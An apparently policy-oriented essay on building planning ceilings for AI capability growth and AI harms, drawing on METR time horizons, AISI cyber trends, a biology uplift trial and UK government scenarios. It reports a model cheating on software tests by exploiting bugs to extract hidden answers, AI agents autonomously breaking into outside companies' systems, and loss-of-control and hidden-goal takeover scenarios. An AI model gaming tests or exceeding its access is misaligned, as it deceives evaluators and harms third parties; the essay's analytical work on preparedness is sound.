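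The body responsible for the ceiling also needs oversight. The parliamentary commission wanted a new nuclear regulator that was independent of operators, politicians and the bodies that promote nuclear power. It wanted the regulator to keep minutes of its dealings with them, and proposed that a permanent parliamentary committee, with independent experts, supervise the regulator. Japanese law now requires the cabinet to report to parliament every year on its response to the commission's findings, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2019).

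If NISA had been responsible for issuing the tsunami ceiling in July 2002, with one year to answer the government scientists' warning, then by July 2003 it would have had to publish either a wave height for Fukushima or a reason for rejecting the warning. The reason might have been bad, but other scientists would have had more than seven years to challenge it before the March 2011 tsunami.

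## What a ceiling on AI capability growth would contain

AI capability has no obvious unit like the metres of water at a particular site used for a tsunami ceiling, so anyone who sets a ceiling on its growth must first choose what to measure. They also need a baseline, ideally a recent and reliable one, and the fastest growth rate that the evidence makes credible. They raise the result for anything that could speed growth up, such as AI systems doing AI research, and lower it for hard limits, such as shortages of chips, electricity or training data. Finally, they give the figure a date and list what it leaves out.

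### The time horizon

The best-known candidate measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit research group, introduced it in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results and estimates the task length at which the system would succeed half the time.

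A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. The two hours are also the time a newcomer to the project would need, and someone who already knew it would usually be faster.

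Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. His objections are a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do a week's work in any job, but a weaker reason not to use the measure for a ceiling that covers only this kind of software work.

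The definition must also include a success rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes with an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer figure suits a planner worried about people who can easily retry after a failure. A company deciding whether to leave an AI system unsupervised needs the 80% figure, or one for an even higher success rate.

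### From 16 hours to the end of 2027

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks in the test were that long, so METR could not say how much higher the true figure was. A ceiling issued now should start from the new measurements METR published in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but the March figure still shows how the calculation works.

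A planner who wanted a ceiling for the end of 2027 had 21 months to cover:

future horizon = baseline × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, according to the online analysis *METR Time Horizons*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of 4 months. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

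| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 months | Horizon at the end of 2027 | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | About 130 hours | 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 5.25 | About 610 hours | 15 weeks |
| 89 days | 7.2 | About 2,300 hours | 58 weeks |

All three rates come from METR's measurements, yet the highest ceiling is 18 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. The 89-day figure was 109 days until METR changed its set of tasks, and at 109 days the ceiling would be about 930 hours. If an authority raised its ceiling from 930 to 2,300 hours without explaining that the increase came mostly from the change of tasks, it would appear to have learned something alarming about AI.

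The growth rate also depends on the starting date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 4.7 months. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) also starts from about 4 minutes and ends at 12 hours, but dates the 4 minutes to March 2024, which implies a doubling every 3.1 months.

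A ceiling is not much use if nobody can tell whether an AI system has passed it. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs to extract a hidden answer. The model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR trusted neither figure. The lower figure is below the March baseline, and the higher is twice what the seven-month rate allows for the end of 2027.

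### How the three rates would have performed

Lee's figures make it possible to test each rate against the past. Suppose one planner had set a ceiling when GPT-4 came out, and a second planner had set one when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

| Start | End | 7-month ceiling | 4-month ceiling | 89-day ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, 4 minutes | December 2024 | 32 minutes | 2.5 hours | 9.7 hours | 40 minutes |
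| December 2024, 40 minutes | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 7.5 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |

The seven-month ceiling fails in both periods, narrowly in the first and badly in the second. The four-month ceiling holds in the first period and probably fails in the second, although uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 leaves some doubt. Only the 89-day ceiling holds in both, but its second success is partly hindsight because METR calculated the rate from much of the same data. In the first period it allowed nearly 15 times what happened, so anyone who had spent heavily to prepare for it would have wasted money.

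AI researchers have also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member writes that, given what AI agents achieved in February 2026, it is no longer very plausible that they would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The staff member's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours. Doubling every four months from 16 hours in March gives only 76 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every 89 days gives 135. A ceiling should not be lower than an informed person's best guess, which is another reason to reject the four-month rate.

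### AI systems that speed up AI research

All three calculations assume steady growth. But if better AI systems help researchers build still better ones, each doubling could come sooner than the last. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for evidence of this and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its main evidence included an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to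 build models, did not explain the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to grade, may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

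The finding still surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In thezvi's own reading, which rests on one measure, the result is also several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project. If he is right, even a scenario written to describe fast progress was too slow on this measure to serve as a ceiling.

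Neither of the two ways to add the effect to a ceiling works well. One is to halve the doubling time from four months to two, which gives 10.5 doublings and a horizon of about 23,000 hours at the end of 2027, or 11 years of one person's work. But this assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up as much as the index did, and it counts some of the acceleration twice, since the four-month rate already includes part of it.

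The other way is to make each doubling shorter than the one before. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches about 2,100 hours at the end of 2027. The total time for all future doublings, however many there are, is:

first doubling time ÷ reduction per doubling = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

With a 20% reduction, the total is 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon before the end of 2027. A small change in a number that nobody can yet measure therefore moves the ceiling from a year of work to infinity. No system can do infinitely long tasks, so in practice something else would set the limit.

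Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first step but changed his view of the second less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block progress at once, but he thinks the shortage could still appear later.

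### What could slow growth down

A hard limit lowers a ceiling only if it takes effect before the ceiling's date. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon needs 50% more computing power, and chip factories and power companies can supply at most ten times today's amount by the end of 2027. The horizon could then double about 5.7 times, reaching roughly 800 hours. This limit would cut the 2,300-hour ceiling by two-thirds but have no effect on the 610-hour one.

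The calculation also assumes that developers cannot get more out of each chip. Anthropic's recent progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that they can. A planner who lowered the ceiling to account for a chip shortage but ignored better methods would set it too low.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been about tenfold since, and it expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. While this training used only a small part of the computing budget, developers could expand it much faster than the budget itself. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. If tenfold growth lasted until the end of 2026 and threefold growth followed, the March baseline of 16 hours would become about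 270 hours at the end of 2027.

AI systems are also weaker at work that computers cannot grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The best models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set. If researchers still have to choose which experiments are worth running, faster coding may speed up AI research less than one would expect from the time horizon.

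These arguments may well describe the most likely path, but a ceiling should not assume a slowdown unless someone can show what will cause it and when. METR saw no sign of a major limit on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. However, Infobae notes that METR changed its view several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

### The British government's AI scenarios

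The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, describes whole futures rather than growth rates. It wrote its first scenarios for the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts, but did not publish them until April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios, each with a capability score from 1 to 5. Two score 5, and the others score 4, 3 and 1. The office warned that parts of the set might soon become dated.

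It published a new set in June 2026, again for 2030, with scores of 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1. The office also redefined the scale, so comparing the two lists could misleadingly suggest that the government had become less worried about rapid progress. A score of 1 now means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, though still poor at long, open-ended tasks, and a 5 means systems that outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.

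The bottom of the range has risen. In "AI Disappoints", the slowest scenario of 2023, AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In "Slow Burn", the slowest scenario of 2026, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Events had already ruled out the old bottom of the range, as they had with the lowest climate emissions scenarios.

The only new scenario with a score of 5 is "Take-Off". From 2029, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and automated AI research leads to rapid further improvement. The systems can pursue goals "over any time horizon", which corresponds to the infinite result from the accelerating formula. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety in the race. A department can use this scenario to test a plan in ways that a figure of 2,300 hours would not allow. But it has no yearly milestones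 in hours, so officials could not use it to check how close the world was getting to that outcome.

The middle scenarios may be less demanding than they look. By 2030, AI systems in these scenarios can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month (about 170 working hours) or longer. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, METR's measure would reach that level in May 2027 with a four-month doubling time, or in March 2028 with a seven-month one. The comparison is loose, because the scenarios cover most remote work and require errors to be rare. Even so, if a planner used the scenarios as a demanding test for 2030, AI systems could surpass the software part two years early.

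The Government Office for Science says that the ends of its scales are not absolute minima or maxima, so AI could go beyond Take-Off. Take-Off can still serve as a planning ceiling, since a sea-level ceiling can also be too low. The office also declined to estimate how likely any scenario is. This avoids false precision, but readers may mistake Take-Off for a forecast, as some did with the highest emissions scenario. A rough statement, such as whether the office considers Take-Off more or less likely than the pandemic in the National Risk Register, would help departments decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

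### A draft ceiling

A usable ceiling for AI capability could combine a number with a storyline.

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI system completes half the time |
| Systems covered | All, including those that developers have not released |
| Baseline | 16 hours in March 2026, a lower bound |
| Growth rate | Doubling every 89 days |
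| Figure | 2,300 hours on 31 December 2027 |
| AI speeding up AI research | A separate storyline based on Take-Off, with an earlier start |
| Hard limits | None subtracted |
| Left out | Work that a computer cannot mark, and physical work by robots |

The ceiling has to cover unreleased systems because the public ones are no longer the most capable. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models better than anything available to the public. If the ceiling counted only public models, capabilities could appear to be below it when a developer had already passed it.

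The 89-day rate is a compromise. It is the only one of the three that held in both past periods, but a planner who gives full weight to METR's findings at Anthropic would want a higher figure. Raising the number much further would make it hard to interpret, because METR cannot time people on tasks that take 11 years. The storyline is a better way to prepare for that kind of growth. It should start before 2029, since the accelerating formula shows that Take-Off's date is an assumption.

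The baseline is the weakest entry and the easiest to improve. If METR used longer tasks and measured the best system's time horizon at 100 hours at the end of 2026, the same growth rate would put the ceiling for the end of 2027 at about 1,700 hours. That would be a quarter lower than before, even though the time horizon had grown sixfold since March.

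## What a ceiling on AI harms would contain

A ceiling of 2,300 hours on the length of software task an AI system can complete is of little use to a water company. Its managers need to know how many customers could lose their supply and for how long, and they can't work out either from task length. The same system might do no damage if its users were careful, or a great deal if criminals had it and their targets had no backups.

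Harm depends on a chain of six factors. An AI system must be capable of the damaging work, somebody must have access to it, and that person must intend harm. The attack must then reach something exposed, such as a hospital's computers, and get past its defences. Finally, the amount of damage depends on how quickly people stop it and repair what they can. A capability ceiling covers only the first factor. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, can cause harm without anyone intending it.

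### An attack on the water supply

Britain's latest National Risk Register offers a starting point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises one of its new scenarios, in which an attacker puts destructive software into a water company's control systems. The company can no longer see or control its equipment, a large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery takes several months. The government puts the chance of such an attack at 5 to 25% and estimates up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

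That scenario involves one company, but AI could make attacks easy enough to launch several at once. Suppose a region has ten water companies, each supplying a million people, and attackers with an advanced AI system strike the four that use similar equipment. Two of the four stop the attack. A single specialist team repairs the other two in turn, taking 20 days for each, so one company's customers wait 20 days for normal service and the other's wait 40. The total loss is 1 million × (20 + 40), or 60 million person-days.

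| Case | Companies that lose service | Person-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 60 million |
| Better AI system defeats a third company | 3 | 120 million |
| Original AI system, second repair team | 2 | 40 million |
| Original AI system, manual operation after 5 days | 2 | 10 million |
| Better AI system, manual operation after 5 days | 3 | 15 million |

With the better AI system, 50% more companies fail but the harm doubles, because the third company's customers have to wait for the repair team. If the companies can run their pumps by hand after five days, the harm from the same AI system is only a quarter of that in the starting case.

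The ceiling should be a storyline in which the six factors fit together, rather than a combination of every factor's worst value. If the factors were independent and each had a 10% chance of being that bad, all six would coincide only one time in a million. But they are not independent. An AI system that finds weaknesses faster also leaves defenders less time to fix them, and cheap access for one gang probably means cheap access for others.

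### Cyber attacks

Capability is easier to measure for cyber attacks than for most other harms. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimates AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the time these horizons take to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

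AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend that passes this check can still fail to predict the next model, so a ceiling needs a margin above even a stable trend.

The right margin is hard to estimate because AISI does not know whether the two models began a faster trend, and its tests are too easy to measure them properly. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

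AISI also simulates longer attacks on company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI acknowledges that these results do not show how well the same attacks would work against a defended company.

Defences vary widely. Two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro). In the United States, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that risk assessments and emergency plans are voluntary for small water systems. Attackers can look for the company with the weakest defences, so a harm ceiling that assumes average defences will be too low.

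### Biological attacks

The best evidence on biology comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

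So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of the AI models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. At the top of that range, about 17% of novices with AI would finish, so a ceiling for those models should be closer to 17% than to 5%.

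There were also signs of a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, although the uncertainty range for that estimate included no effect.

The trial cannot set a limit for later models. The 2025 models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, which better models may not do. Users may also get better at using the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suit a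 worst-case estimate.

In one respect, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project.

AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. The same review cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than those with only the internet. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A ceiling for later models should allow for some of this advantage carrying over into the laboratory.

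Developers' own null results need similar caution. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) concluded that neither Beam nor a rival model, Kimi K3, gave novices material help in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. But the trial was small, its results included a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

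### Loss of control

For loss of control, researchers do not even agree on which events count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, propose a scale based on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
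- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from an American government threshold for national emergencies.

The scale doesn't distinguish between sudden and gradual damage, because Stix and colleagues had little information on persistence and used the same cost estimate for both measures. An event that did $2 billion of damage in an hour would score the same as one that did it over a year, though planners would have far more time to respond to the second. A harm ceiling should state the duration separately.

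The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The least costly would cost about $30 billion, and four end in human extinction. Planners therefore had little guidance when a smaller event happened in July 2026.

A combination of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database. ITPro lists this among several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems autonomously. In another, four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems.

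The Hugging Face incident would probably be a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. It seems to meet the definition of loss of control in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct a model. But it does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

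A small incident can test the assumptions behind a large scenario. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that made research ten times faster before its developer's safety teams feared it might soon hack its way out. OpenAI's models broke into another company without any known acceleration on that scale. The hypothetical system is also dangerous before its public release, while the developer is using it for research, so a ceiling that counts danger only from release would start too late.

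A much worse event remains possible. In the British government's "Take-Off" scenario, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Human decisions partly determine how much control they have. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where AI systems work, which resources they can reach and what they are allowed to do. Those limits reduce exposure even if nobody can identify a system's goals.

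### A draft ceiling for three harms

| Part | Cyber attack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Person-days without a service | Deaths and illnesses | Cost, and days until people regain control |
| Capability | Completes long attacks without help | Gives reliable advice to someone with basic training | Many agents act together |
| Access | Criminals obtain a leading system | A user gets round a public model's safeguards | The developer is testing it before release |
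| Intent | Ransom or sabotage | Mass harm | None needed |
| Exposure | Several companies with similar equipment | A population with little immunity | Every system the agents can reach |
| Defences | Weaker companies fail | Checks on dangerous materials fail | Isolation fails |
| Response | Repairs wait for scarce specialists | Vaccines arrive after the disease has spread | The developer is slow to trace the cause |

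Each column is one storyline, and officials could add others. To turn a column into a ceiling, they would give it a date and estimate each factor, as in the water example. They should publish the factors separately so that, if the ceiling later rose, users could see whether AI systems had improved or the country's defences had deteriorated.

### What governments have adopted

Britain has no single AI ceiling of this kind in its public register. In 2023, the register first classed AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a long-term danger rather than a sudden emergency. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* noted that the register gave no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. The 2025 edition kept the label, and the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* now covers AI alongside dangers such as climate change and biodiversity loss.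 This classification suits gradual changes, such as a loss of jobs or trust, but it does not give hospitals a specific emergency to use in an exercise.

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the security minister did not commit to this but said that the technology department's separate AI risk register already includes them.

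The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and the police. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* linked these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Listing the consequence instead of the technology makes sense, because a water company has to restore the supply whether or not AI helped the attacker. But a scenario with one victim leaves out simultaneous attacks on several organisations, which AI may make easier.

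In October 2026 the British government said it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans had no timetable and put no obligation on developers. She also told ITPro that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims. Officials would then hear about damage to a water company, for example, but might learn little about the AI system that caused it.

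California and the European Union put more responsibility on developers. Stix and colleagues report that a California law requires developers to identify and report loss-of-control incidents, and the EU's code requires them to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. These rules could produce evidence for a harm ceiling, but someone would still have to turn it into scenarios for hospitals and water companies.

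### Developers' danger thresholds

Several AI developers set danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Wasil and colleagues use two in their scenario, a "high" score in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and ASL-3 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Like a planning ceiling, a threshold describes a danger in advance and requires action even if people disagree about how likely the danger is.

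Unlike a harm ceiling, a threshold describes a model rather than what could happen to everyone else. If a developer finds that its model has crossed a threshold, adds safeguards and releases it, a hospital still does not know how many days it might have to work without computers. The developer also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, a conflict of interest much like TEPCO's when it set its own tsunami ceiling.

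A planning ceiling has to cover the total danger, but developers may also measure only the "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds. Reflection's trial, for example, tested whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3 did, to inform the company's estimate of marginal risk. That is a fair way to judge one release, but small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each made attackers 10% more effective, none would look alarming on its own, yet attackers would end up 2.6 times as effective.

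### Should governments plan for the worst?

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd of RAND, an American research institute, argue that governments should prepare now for disruption from AI, whether or not they expect it to advance quickly. Events often force a new agenda on national leaders, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. In those cases officials could see many of the underlying trends, but they had to improvise because they had not planned for the most difficult consequences. Chorev and Predd think AI could bring even greater disruption, perhaps this decade, and predict that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

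Their argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a forecast, but their examples are all crises that happened. A fair test would also count the worst cases that never happened, including any that governments spent heavily on. Officials can't know in advance which of the measures that look unnecessary really are.

Critics can also object that some worst cases are impossible to disprove. If a scenario has no date, a year without a disaster doesn't count against it, because the disaster could still come. Wasil and colleagues warn that scientists may not agree on the danger until an emergency is close, which means that disagreement among scientists doesn't count against their scenario either. But they also list the assumptions behind it, such as that AI capabilities could improve faster than methods of controlling them. Officials can check assumptions like these, and they should drop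 or rewrite a scenario if the evidence turns against its main ones.

Dramatic scenarios can also draw attention away from more likely harms. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders would never let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, so planning for that case could distract from human mistakes. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls it dangerous to bet on any single story about AI and recommends a strategy that works across several possible futures. This is a good reason to prefer preparations that help in more than one scenario, such as manual pumps, which would keep water flowing after an ordinary cyber attack, a software failure or an attack by an AI system.

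The objection about power is harder to answer with better planning. The title of Merion West's interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, states the fear. A government that expects a catastrophe can use it to justify measures that voters would otherwise reject, such as surveillance or control over companies. Britain's AI minister has promised to "use every power at our disposal", although Polo complained that the minister's plans contained no new regulatory power. A harm ceiling should not give officials any powers by itself. If they want emergency powers for a scenario, legislators should vote on those powers separately and set an expiry date.

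## How often AI ceilings would need reissuing, and by whom

An AI ceiling can go out of date while hospitals and water companies are still preparing for it. A coastal planner can allow for another ten years of sea-level rise by adding some centimetres to a wall. But AI capability, at least as measured by the time horizon, grows exponentially, so each extra doubling a ceiling has to cover makes it twice as high.

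### Headroom when growth is exponential

For sea level, the headroom had to cover the fastest plausible yearly rise over the interval between reissues plus the lead time. With exponential growth, headroom becomes a ratio:

ceiling ÷ present level ≥ 2^((interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months, users need 12 months to change their plans, and the authority reissues the ceiling once a year. The ceiling must cover 24 months, or six doublings, so it has to be at least 64 times the present level. If the authority reissues it every three months, the ceiling must cover 15 months, so about 13 times the present level is enough.

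| Interval | Lead time | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 11 | 64 | 300 |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4.4 | 13 | 35 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 4.4 | 13 | 35 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Cutting the lead time from 12 months to 3 helps as much as moving from yearly to quarterly reissues, because only the sum of the lead time and the time between reissues matters. Cutting the lead time may also be cheaper. A water company that has already trained its staff to run the pumps by hand can switch to manual operation within days, so it has less need for a new ceiling every quarter.

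Some users cannot move that fast. If a hospital needs three years to replace its computer systems, the lead time alone covers nine doublings, a factor of 512. Quarterly reissues would not help much, and a ceiling that high would be of little use to the hospital. The hospital would do better to practise working without computers, which is useful however high the ceiling is.

If an authority publishes a table of ceilings for future dates, as it can for a steadily rising sea, it need not reissue them merely because AI has improved as expected. But the assumed growth rate may be wrong. If the table assumes that capability doubles every 4 months and it actually doubles every 89 days, capability will be about 20% above the table after three months and more than twice as high after a year. Quarterly checks would catch the error while it was still small.

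The table also has to extend far enough ahead to cover its users' lead times. The draft ceiling of 2,300 hours runs to the end of 2027, so a user with a 12-month lead time needs its replacement by the end of 2026.

A slowdown would justify longer intervals between reissues. Headroom of 13 times the present level lasts 15 months with a 4-month doubling time and about 26 months with a 7-month one. Subtracting a year of lead time leaves 3 months between reissues in the first case and 14 in the second. With an 89-day doubling time, the same headroom would last only 11 months, which is shorter than the lead time, so users would run out of time however often the authority reissued the ceiling.

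Outsiders could easily mistake a gap between releases for a slowdown. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, its rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. An authority should therefore wait for perhaps a year of slower results, from both internal and public models, before lengthening the interval between revisions.

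### How quickly evidence reaches planners

The formula assumes that the authority knows the current level of capability, but its evidence is always somewhat old. The British government's first AI scenarios, for example, were 17 months old when it published them. With a doubling every four months, capability would have grown 19-fold in that time. The authority has to add this delay to the interval and the lead time.

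| Publication | Editions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's AI scenarios | November 2023, June 2026 | 31 months |
| UK National Risk Register | 2023, 2025, July 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| Anthropic's risk reports | February and August 2026, after a 2025 pilot | About 6 months |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | October 2025; March, May and November 2026 | 2 to 6 months |
| METR's risk report on several developers | May 2026 | None fixed |
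| AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks | November 2025, February 2026 | 3 months |

The measurements come out every few months, but the scenarios officials are supposed to plan around are published a year or more apart. According to Global Government Forum, the government's chief scientific adviser wants departments to use the AI scenarios as a "shared baseline". At a 4-month doubling time, a baseline that stands for 31 months would have to allow for more than 200-fold growth, not counting lead time.

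METR's industry assessment is the most suitable template for a regular AI ceiling. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies shared their most capable internal models for it, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. METR's *Featured Research* dates the report to 19 May, about seven weeks after the period it covers. At a 4-month doubling time, that delay adds about 30% to the headroom required. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

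### Three triggers and a six-month limit

A test that has become too easy should trigger a review of the ceiling before the test fails completely. METR's original tasks stopped giving reliable results at a time horizon of about 16 hours. If harder tasks take eight months to build and the time horizon doubles every four months, work on them should start two doublings earlier, at 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that level before METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

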